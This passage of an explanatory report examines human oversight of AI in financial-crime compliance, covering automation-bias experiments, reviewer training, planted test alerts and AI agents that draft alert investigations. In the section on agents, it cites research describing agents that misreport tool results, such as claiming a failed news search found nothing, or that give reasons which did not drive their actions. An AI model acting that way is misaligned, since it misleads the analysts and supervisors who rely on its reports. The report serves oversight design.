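Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A compliance manager who surveys analysts about how much they trust the software will therefore learn little about how they use it.

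### How the result became a story about blind trust

Some accounts of the experiment report nearly the opposite of what happened. The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, which ran the study, at first described the result correctly in *Fair decision-making* (2024), which said that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its announcement of the full report, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), said instead that they were "just as likely to follow" an AI whether or not it was programmed to be fair.

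The "just as likely" comparison is true but easy to misread, because it gives neither rate and would also be true of people who followed both AIs every time. Pulse-Z, a news site, wrote that people "often blindly follow" AI recommendations, but later in the same article it says that people often ignore them.

A company whose staff trust the software blindly would need to make them more sceptical to improve its reviews. More scepticism wouldn't have helped these professionals, who already rejected much of the software's advice but were no more likely to reject it when it was discriminatory.

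### What the interviewees wanted

The researchers later interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, and seven of them, all from the Italian side, also joined group discussions. The group is too small to show how common a view is, and the report's tables are inconsistent about the interviewees' nationalities and jobs. But the interviews suggest reasons for the choices, which the experiment alone couldn't provide.

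When their idea of fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, the interviewees generally put the employer first. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one interviewee from the finance sector. Such a person could know that a recommendation is unfair, have full authority to reject it and still accept it. The branch employee at U.S. Bank who hesitated to question a valuable customer had a similar conflict. More training on how the software works would do little for either of them. Their employers would have to make clear that they want staff to object.

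The interviewees also wanted guidance on when to override. Without it, a reviewer who disagrees with a score can't tell whether she is correcting a mistake or just preferring her own opinion. The researchers suggest that overrides should rest on things that only a person can judge. A bank could, for example, allow reviewers to overrule a score only if they have found a relevant fact that the software didn't have, and require them to record it. A bad feeling about the café owner wouldn't be enough, but something the analyst learned by telephoning him could be.

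Several interviewees thought they were better than the AI at seeing how an applicant's characteristics fit together. For instance, a middling income means something different at 25 than at 60. They were probably wrong about the AI, because its models could take such combinations into account. The explanations on the screen gave each characteristic its own plus or minus, which made the models look simpler than they were. Compliance software often explains an alert with a similar list of separate reasons, so analysts could make the same mistake.

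Participants in the group discussions also said that they would trust the AI more if they could see its recommendations turn out well. They couldn't see outcomes during the experiment, and many compliance analysts don't see them in their work either.

### How far this applies to reviewing alerts

The task differed greatly from reviewing alerts, where most of an analyst's job is checking. The professionals already had all the information the AI used, and couldn't open a file or call anyone to find out more. The experiment therefore tested how much weight people give to an AI's recommendation, but couldn't test whether they would bother to check it.

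Agreeing with the AI also took the same effort as disagreeing, a single click, whereas at Cigna signing the denials was much quicker than questioning them. The professionals in the experiment had only 12 decisions to make, with no queue behind them and no manager counting their decisions. The 55% is therefore not evidence that analysts with 200 alerts a day would be as independent. The result isn't universal even in hiring. Participants in a University of Washington study mirrored the racial bias of simulated AI advice, as HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reported.

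The professionals also had little at stake. Ignoring the AI cost a professional less than a euro on average, and only the applicant lost anything from an unfair choice. A recruiter who might have to defend a decision in court would perhaps examine both the advice and her own preferences more carefully.

Some evidence from real work is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Since 2023, its software has suggested candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters can look through the suggestions or skip them and run their own search. Over 27 months and nearly 59,000 vacancies, the AI's suggestions alone were the least fair to both genders, and recruiters working alone did better. Recruiters who first looked at the suggestions and then searched for more candidates did best.

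The comparison can't isolate the AI's effect, because the recruiters chose when to use it, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy was to fill. The AI may have helped, or the recruiters may have used it for vacancies where a balanced list was easier to produce. Kaya and Bogers measured whom the recruiters viewed and contacted, but not who got the jobs, which Jobindex doesn't know.

Another difference, which may matter more, is that Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, birth dates and gender from its recruiters, whereas the professionals in the Commission's experiment saw gender and nationality at the top of the screen. Compliance teams can sometimes do the same. An officer deciding whether two taxi receipts are duplicates doesn't need to know whose they are, but an analyst needs the customer's name to check a sanctions match.

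## Experiments on training reviewers and keeping them attentive

The Commission's recruiters and bankers ignored much of their software's advice. In experiments with doctors, the more common problem is following wrong advice. A compliance team has to avoid both problems, so a good remedy makes reviewers reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this, since it can rise simply because people agree more often with a system that is usually right.

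### Training and experience

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors didn't have to use the chatbot, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

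The gap on the three flawed cases was probably about twice as large. It would have been about 28 points if the groups did equally well on the other three cases, where both had sound advice.

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It does show that a certificate in AI literacy is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch errors.

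Teaching people where a particular system fails looks more promising than teaching them about AI in general. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), researchers told participants which kinds of cases the AI tended to get wrong. This made people more accurate in two tasks, judging reviews and identifying birds. They overrode more of the AI's systematic failures and relied on it more for everything else. In another task, people were already about 90% accurate and had little to gain.

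*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) found that introducing people to the AI's strengths and weaknesses raised accuracy by 5.4% on a task with road images but made no difference on multiple-choice exam questions.

A compliance team can train reviewers only on the failures it knows about. If it has never re-examined cleared alerts, it will know about the false positives but few of the missed cases.

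Experience helps, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each image came with a rating that the researchers had made up but presented as an AI's. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
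|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the beginners, but still misread most of the images that came with it. Very experienced readers did better in a smaller 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but didn't change the very experienced readers' ratings. Each of those figures is based on only 30 readings.

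Experience may protect compliance analysts less than it protects radiologists. Radiologists often learn from a biopsy whether a suspicion was right, but an analyst may review alerts for ten years without learning which of her clearances were wrong.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

A few trials have tested whether explanations of a model's score help professional fraud analysts. In 2021, Sérgio Jesus and colleagues, many of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, gave analysts real transactions in three forms: the data alone, the data with the model's score, and the data with the score and an explanation. The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them less accurate, and adding the explanation recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Kasun Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment under more realistic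 conditions and found no evidence that the explanations helped. Both experiments involved very few analysts, so neither is conclusive, but the analysts' task was much closer to alert review than reading mammograms is.

Larger experiments with other people suggest why explanations disappoint. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. With a richer interface, participants followed right advice in 77.4% of cases instead of 67.8%. They rejected wrong advice in 35.4% of cases instead of 43.8%, although this second difference was not statistically significant. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer, overall accuracy rises from about 62% to 67%. A manager would probably call that an improvement, even though participants caught no more of the AI's errors and may have caught fewer.

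Citations have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with an AI's help. When the AI's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong were more likely to adopt a correct answer (77% instead of 34%), but physicians who had been right were less likely to resist an incorrect one (35% instead of 92%). A compliance tool that reports "three news articles link this distributor to bribery" could persuade an analyst in the same way. She would have to open the articles to find out whether they concern someone else with the same name.

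An explanation may be more useful if it shows the reviewer where to look. Sánchez hypothesises that AI has helped doctors most when it marked a spot on an image that they could quickly inspect, and less when it offered a fluent diagnosis that was nearly as hard to check as to work out. If he is right, an alert should link to the café owner's four deposits so that the analyst can check them, instead of opening with a paragraph about why the owner is probably laundering money.

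Pointing reviewers to some items can also make them miss others. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. An analyst whose screen highlights the four deposits might similarly pay too little attention to the wire transfer abroad.

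### Deciding before seeing the score

A company can hide the machine's answer, which might sway reviewers, until they have written down their own. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

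More recent results are less clear. Koshy, Olson and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, some of whom saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and some afterwards. In both groups, the AI then wrote a comparison of the two opinions, noting where they differed. *AI Consilium* (2026), a later review of such trials, reports that both groups did better than clinicians using conventional resources. So reviewers may not need to give their own opinion first, at least when the software points out disagreements.

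Committing to an answer before consulting an AI isn't enough to stop people from deferring to it when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, stated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. When participants received no feedback, a chatbot that was wrong every time persuaded them in 48% of conversations. The questions were deliberately hard, and students in an earlier test had got only 47% right when choosing between two options, so many participants probably had little confidence in their initial answers.

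Software can hide an alert's score and recommended action until the analyst has recorded a decision, though her view still won't be completely independent because she knows the software flagged something. This would slow her down, so a bank might do it for one alert in ten. The records would also show how often she changed her mind after seeing the score, which is useful evidence if a customer later argues that she just followed it.

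### Warnings, prompts and second opinions

The University of Washington's 2025 hiring experiment tested whether reflecting beforehand makes people less likely to copy a biased system's choices. Some of the 528 participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious links between groups and traits. This made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and occupation. The exercise is cheap, but the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through a month of reviewing alerts. Because the exercise addresses prejudice, it would also do little to help an analyst spot a false invoice.

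Plain warnings help somewhat. In the first of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, researchers told all participants how reliable the AI was, in terms of either its accuracy or its risk of error. Those told the risk of error followed fewer incorrect suggestions, so "wrong in 10% of cases" may be a better label than "90% accurate". A general warning also helped in another experiment, but in the third, people with AI support and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

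What a prompt asks can matter more than whether reviewers get one. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked an AI's plans and drafts for errors. Those who got a prompt about the plan's assumptions judged it most accurately, while those who got a "what if" prompt did slightly worse than those with no prompt. A compliance tool could display the question "What has the software assumed about this customer's business?", which would at least direct the analyst to the customer file.

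The strongest result for a prompt comes from a follow-up to the trial in Pakistan. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating that combined output from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

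The traffic light in effect gave the doctors a second opinion. They may have thought harder when it was red, or may simply have trusted three models over one. If they simply trusted the models, a green light on a wrong answer could make them more likely to accept it. In compliance, three models are also less independent if they all work from the same incomplete customer file. A bank that tries this should check what happens to the alerts that every model gets wrong.

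### The effort of disagreeing

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that closely resembles document checking in compliance. They showed 2,784 people tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, along with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one.

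The extra typing made people flag fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy didn't fall. The effect was small, but the typing added only a little work. An analyst who has to write two pages to escalate an alert and nothing to clear it has a much stronger reason to clear it. The US guidance that lets banks skip the paperwork when they decide not to report a customer also makes not reporting less work. A bank could correct for this by requiring one sentence of reasons for either decision.

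A 75p bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants, on top of a £1.95 fee, made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may already have been doing their best.

Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts because they accepted fewer wrong figures. This doesn't show that a company should hire sceptics, because the researchers measured these attitudes but couldn't assign them, and the sceptics also rejected more correct figures. In an alert queue, that tendency could become algorithm aversion.

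The results by type of error are more useful for training. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to recognise. A careful analyst who doesn't know what structuring is could check every figure in the café owner's file and see nothing wrong with four deposits just under $10,000.

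Time logs wouldn't have identified the mistakes. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they judged it correctly or not.

### Why people miss rare things

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a company would tolerate, including in 30% of the later mammograms and half of the doctors' cases. Real reviewers may go days without seeing an important error, which makes errors harder to catch.

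In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues simulated baggage screening by asking volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who rarely find anything learn to expect nothing, so they stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report a find.

Professionals also miss more cases when cases are rare. In 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues added test mammograms to the normal workload of a screening centre, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, compared with about 12% when they read the same images in a session where half showed cancer.

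People also become worse at detecting infrequent signals the longer they watch, according to evidence reviewed in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. Reliable software can make them complacent as well. Research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that people notice more of a system's failures when it fails often, but even then they detect fewer errors than when they do the task by hand. Improving the software could therefore make people more likely to miss its remaining errors.

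Telling reviewers to check everything may not keep them engaged. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops didn't measure whether these approaches found more errors, and an analyst who checks only borderline scores will miss a serious case with a very low score.

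### Planted test cases and feedback

The fictional threats in airport X-ray images, which the EDPS describes, also counter rarity, because they give screeners something to find regularly.

An analyst who reviews 18 alerts a day, 5% of which deserve a report, sees about one real case a day. Adding one planted case a day would raise the share of alerts worth escalating to about 10% and take 20 minutes of the analyst's time. Over a year of 220 working days, it would also give the bank 220 decisions per analyst with known answers, which would measure missed cases far better than an override rate does.

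The test alerts have to look real, or analysts will learn to recognise them. They also need to include cases the software scored as low risk, since analysts are most likely to clear those without reading them. The software must reveal each test before anyone reports a fictional customer to the authorities or freezes an account. A bank should also watch for a rise in false alarms, because people who expect to find something are more likely to see things that aren't there.

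No well-known published trial has tested planted alerts in a compliance team. Banks feed test names into their sanctions software, but this usually tests whether the software raises an alert, not whether the analyst handles it properly. Planted alerts may have a smaller effect on reviewers than in an airport, because alert review involves reading and reasoning as well as spotting an object. The effect could also be larger, because analysts otherwise get so little feedback.

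The experiment by Jones and colleagues is good evidence that such feedback helps. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong only 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people could not tell the reliable chatbot from the unreliable one. With feedback, they learned from only a handful of conversations. Most relied heavily on the chatbot at first and became more careful only when they saw it fail.

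This is a reason for compliance teams to return quality-check results to the analyst who made the decision, preferably within days. She can learn from a monthly error rate that she made three mistakes, but not which clue she missed in each.

### When people and AI do better together

Even an attentive reviewer may not improve on the software. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. This may be because people who are better than the AI at a task can also tell when it is wrong.

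Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly. The people alone got slightly more than a third right, and picking the best AI on the team for each question would have given about three quarters. This is an encouraging exception, because the people added something despite being much weaker than the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), by contrast, showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17 points on questions the AI had got right but produced no significant gain on those it had got wrong.

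Some well-known successes with AI support don't show whether human reviewers improve on AI working alone. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers without AI, and had 44% less reading to do. That is a strong reason to use AI in screening, but the trial had no group screened by AI alone.

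A bank can use old cases with known answers to compare the software alone, analysts without the software's score, and analysts with it, separately for each type of alert. If analysts with the score catch fewer launderers than the software alone, the bank has to change how it combines the two, even where the law requires a person to decide.

### A course for alert reviewers

A course based on this evidence would start with real examples of each type of error the team's own software makes, and with the legal and accounting rules an analyst needs to recognise them. For example, the manufacturer's compliance officer would see Portuguese expense claims that the tool had misread, and a bank's analyst would see a structuring case that got a low score because the deposits went to different branches. The course would spend little time on how AI works in general.

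Most of the course would be practice. In a breast-screening study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, readers trained with a ten-minute video and 100 cases that showed both the AI's decision and the true answer. A compliance team could use 100 solved alerts similarly, but have the analyst decide before seeing the software's decision or the correct answer. The software should be wrong in perhaps 30 of them, with both false positives and false negatives. Errors should be rarer in later exercises, so that analysts don't come to expect one in every three files.

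After each alert, the analyst would see the right answer and the clue that pointed to it. To pass, she would have to catch most of the wrong outputs and also accept most of the right ones, since anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. The result would be approximate, because an analyst who normally catches 80% of wrong outputs could easily catch anywhere from 20 to 28 of 30.

The course also has to teach the company's override rule, for example that an analyst must name a fact the software lacked or misread. Analysts should practise on the real screen and form, because they will click "confirm" instead if applying the rule takes 15 minutes of paperwork.

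Afterwards, planted alerts and prompt quality-check results would continue to give analysts feedback. Analysts should also review some cases without software, because their skills may fade. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The drop may have had another cause, but a bank will still want analysts who can work without the software if it fails for a week.

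Some parts of this course are much better supported than others. Experiments support feedback and knowledge of specific errors, though the participants were students and online volunteers. The override rule rests mostly on common sense. None of the training experiments described here used compliance analysts or followed people for months, and none tested all the parts together. A large bank could do so fairly easily by giving the course to a random half of its new analysts and comparing how many planted alerts each half catches three months later.

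## AI agents that investigate alerts and leave a person to sign

In most of these experiments, the software gave reviewers advice about facts they could already see. Some banks now use AI agents that gather the facts as well. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a multi-step task without anyone programming each step.

Suppose an agent gets the alert about the café owner. It retrieves two years of transactions, the customer file and any earlier alerts, looks up the foreign company in a register and searches the news. It then writes a half-page draft, in which it concludes that summer trade explains the cash and that the $37,000 paid for a coffee roaster, and proposes clearing the alert. An analyst reads the draft and either approves it or sends it back.

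### What banks have disclosed

The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) describes one such agent. FIS, which supplies software to banks, put the agent on general sale in the US in October 2026. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and Amalgamated Bank, which helped design it, is now deploying it. The agent compares each alert with the customer's normal activity, for example to distinguish a seasonal rise in cash deposits from structuring. It can only recommend an outcome, and no case closes until an analyst confirms it. Each statement in the agent's draft links to a record, document or cheque image, and the system logs the recommendation, the reasons and the analyst's decision.

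Amalgamated projects that the agent will cut the time for a first review by more than 90% and for a deeper investigation by about 98%. If the projections are right, a 20-minute review would take less than two minutes and a three-hour investigation about four minutes. An investigator would probably struggle to find out in four minutes whether the agent had overlooked something.

Starling, a British online bank, may go further. Its agent investigates a payment alert, writes the audit trail and reaches a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026). The bank has not disclosed how far people review those decisions, how many alerts the agent handles or how often it is wrong.

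In 2024, the FCA fined Starling £29 million, partly over its sanctions screening. Until early 2023, the bank checked customers against only part of the UK sanctions list. Customers on the rest of the list never triggered an alert, so investigating alerts faster wouldn't have caught them.

The few measured results mostly concern time. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The consultancy McKinsey says it has seen banks cut the human time spent on payment alerts by more than 40% (The Tribune, *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*). McKinsey also found the agents' reports more complete than analysts' when measured against a checklist. But a report can satisfy a checklist by including a section on where the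 money came from, even if that section is wrong. None of these results shows how many alerts involving real crime the agents cleared.

### What changes for the reviewer

An analyst who sees a score of 30 out of 100 still has to work out what happened, whereas one who reads half a page about summer trade and a coffee roaster already has an explanation and has to think of a reason to doubt it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. It is a position paper and draws mostly on research outside compliance, but the physicians who gave up correct answers when an AI cited a source made the same mistake.

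The agent also chooses which evidence to include in the draft. Links to source records let the analyst check the statements in the draft, but they don't show her what was left out. Every statement about the café owner could be accurate even if the agent never mentioned that he had opened a second account in his wife's name, or that the foreign company was only three weeks old. To find either fact, the analyst would have to search the bank's records herself, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

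An analyst can't spot some errors by reading the draft alone. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that misreport what their tools returned, or give reasons that don't reflect what drove their actions. An agent might write that a news search found nothing about the customer when the search had failed. The analyst needs to see the search log as well as the draft.

The same agent can also reach different conclusions about the same case. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* reports that in the least consistent of the published evaluations, about one run in four gave a different answer to the same input. An analyst who sees only one draft can't tell whether a second run would have recommended escalating the case. A bank could run the agent twice on each alert and have a person investigate whenever the answers differ,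 although both runs could make the same mistake.

An analyst who spends two minutes on each draft can get through 180 in a six-hour day, compared with 18 full reviews. Mitchell and colleagues call one likely result "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. If the bank or its supplier then trains the agent on those approvals, the careless ones would train it to repeat its errors.

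### Reading every draft or redoing a sample

In an invented example, an agent proposes to clear 10,000 alerts and is wrong about 100 of them. The bank could have analysts spend two minutes reading each draft, which would take 333 hours and find 30 errors if they catch 30% of them. Or it could have experienced investigators redo a random 500 alerts from scratch, at 20 minutes each, without seeing the drafts. That would take 167 hours and find about five errors, assuming the investigators make none themselves.

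| | Read every draft | Redo a random 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per alert | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total time | 333 hours | 167 hours |
| Errors found | 30 | About 5 |
| Time per error found | 11 hours | 33 hours |
| What the bank learns about the agent's errors | There were at least 30 | There were about 100 |

Analysts find three times as many errors per hour by reading, but the bank can't tell how many they missed. If they find 30, the agent may have made 30 errors or 300. If they find only ten in the next batch, the agent may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped reading.

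The sample helps distinguish these possibilities. Five errors in 500 suggest about 100 in the whole batch, although the true number could plausibly be between about 30 and 230. The readers found only 30, so they are probably missing most of the errors. But the sample would be a poor replacement for reading, because only the five errors in it would be corrected.

Doing both takes 500 hours, compared with 3,333 hours for analysts to investigate all 10,000 alerts. It still leaves about two thirds of the errors uncorrected, so the bank also has to act on what it learns. Suppose three of the five errors in the sample involve businesses that handle a lot of cash. Three cases are only a hint, but the bank could follow it up by redoing every alert of that type. If there are 600 of them, containing 60 of the agent's errors, redoing them takes 200 hours and finds twice as many errors as reading all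 10,000 drafts. An agent that misunderstands one type of business may repeat the mistake every time, which makes its errors easier to track down than the varied errors of 50 analysts.

The value of reading every draft depends on how many errors analysts catch. Reading a draft takes a tenth as long as redoing the case, so it finds more errors per hour only if analysts catch more than 10% of them. If fatigue lowers their catch rate to 5%, they will find five errors in 333 hours, whereas redoing 1,000 random alerts in the same time would find ten. The bank can estimate the catch rate by drawing its sample from drafts that analysts have already signed and counting how many of the errors they caught. One batch contains too few errors for a reliable estimate, so the bank would have to combine several batches or plant test cases.

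### Who will be able to redo the cases

An analyst who investigates 18 alerts a day gets through nearly 4,000 in a year and learns, for example, what an ordinary café's accounts look like. If she reads an agent's summaries instead, she sees many more cases but does much less of the investigating that would teach her to question the summaries.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this problem an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and distinguish experts whose skills fade from beginners who may never acquire them. The second problem could be worse for a bank, because its junior analysts would normally become its investigators, and within a few years the bank might have nobody who could redo 500 alerts properly.

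Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate overseers between tasks and set aside work that preserves their skills. Redoing the sample could provide that work. In the example above, if the same people read the drafts and redo the sample, they will spend a third of their time on full investigations. A beginner's mistakes would distort the measured error rate, however, so an experienced investigator should independently work on the same case. The two could compare findings, and the beginner would learn what she missed.

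This makes the sample more expensive, and a bank that bought the agent to cut staff may be reluctant to pay for it. But the practice also prepares people to take over if the agent fails.

### What supervisors expect

US supervisors have published several texts that concern agents, but none of them says how closely a person must check an agent's draft.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, published *GenAI* in December 2025. In it, FINRA warns of agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or take so many steps that nobody can trace the result. It says firms may want to consider where to put a person in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. It also suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and regularly check for errors.

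These are suggestions, but brokers already have a binding duty to maintain a reasonably designed supervisory system, including when they use an agent to look for insider dealing. Greg Ruppert, a FINRA executive, said in January 2026 that firms were beginning to explore agents for trade and money-laundering surveillance, with varying levels of human oversight (Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*).

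The US banking agencies revised their guidance on models in April 2026 but left agents out. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and expects each bank's own risk management to determine the controls. Two of its ideas would still suit agents. "Outcomes analysis" compares a model's outputs with what happened, and "effective challenge" is criticism from independent experts with enough influence to force changes. An analyst who may reject a draft but can't get anyone to fix the agent does not provide effective challenge.

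The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. The OCC announced it to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used for anti-money-laundering compliance.

In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic AI. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. A rule-based agent that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may also consider whether the bank can reverse a decision and how much the agent may do by itself. They will therefore probably look more closely at an agent that closes alerts alone than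 at Amalgamated's, which only recommends. The framework imposes no new requirements, but National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to consider human approval for consequential decisions and records that let them reconstruct what an agent did.

The OCC used AI to help write the framework and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Like an analyst's signature, this statement shows that someone took responsibility, but not how much they checked.

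US regulators are asking banks how they limit and monitor AI agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how they would shut an agent down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in Khaleej Times.

AMLA's draft would let firms in the EU close cases automatically only if automated analysis has found nothing suspicious. That condition offers little protection if the agent does the analysis itself. If the agent proposes closing the customer's account, Article 76(5) will apply. It requires meaningful intervention, which an analyst who only skims the agent's draft is unlikely to provide.

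### Letting agents clear simple alerts alone

Some suppliers want to drop the human signature for low-risk alerts. Madhu Nadig, co-founder of the compliance software company Flagright, told PYMNTS in *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock* that agents could clear the low-risk alerts from a backlog of 100,000 within minutes. Coinbase had a backlog of about that size.

Nadig sells such agents, but there is a reasonable argument for the idea. Most alerts are false positives, and a tired analyst who signs 180 drafts a day may add very little. Her signature could do harm if managers take it as proof that somebody investigated each case. A bank that openly relies on the agent at least knows it has to test the agent. An imperfect agent could also improve on poorly trained reviewers, such as some of Coinbase's contractors.

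Cost will also push banks toward less human review. McKinsey estimates that human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the cost of running an AI agent on a customer service task in banking. It suggests checking samples instead of every output, but cautions that regulated work needs more care.

The main difficulty is deciding which alerts are simple. Criminals try to make their transactions look ordinary, and the café owner's four deposits might well get a low risk score. Someone who learns which transactions the agent clears can repeat them, possibly through hundreds of accounts. Community Federal Savings Bank's triage system has already closed alerts that needed a person. Beginners also learn on simple alerts.

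A bank could start with a narrow type of alert that it can define without using the agent's risk score, such as repeated alerts on a company's monthly payroll when the amount and the recipients haven't changed. It would first have investigators redo a random sample of these alerts. If they redid 300 and found no errors, the bank could be 95% confident that the agent was wrong on no more than about 1% of these alerts. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would have to redo about 3,000 without finding an error, which would take 1,000 hours.

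A limit of 1% might be acceptable for payroll alerts, but probably not for alerts about payments to newly formed foreign companies, which a person should keep investigating. The bank would also have to keep sampling after it stopped requiring a signature, and decide in advance how many errors would make it bring the analysts back. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the earlier results no longer show how well the agent works, and the bank should restore human review until it has tested the new version.
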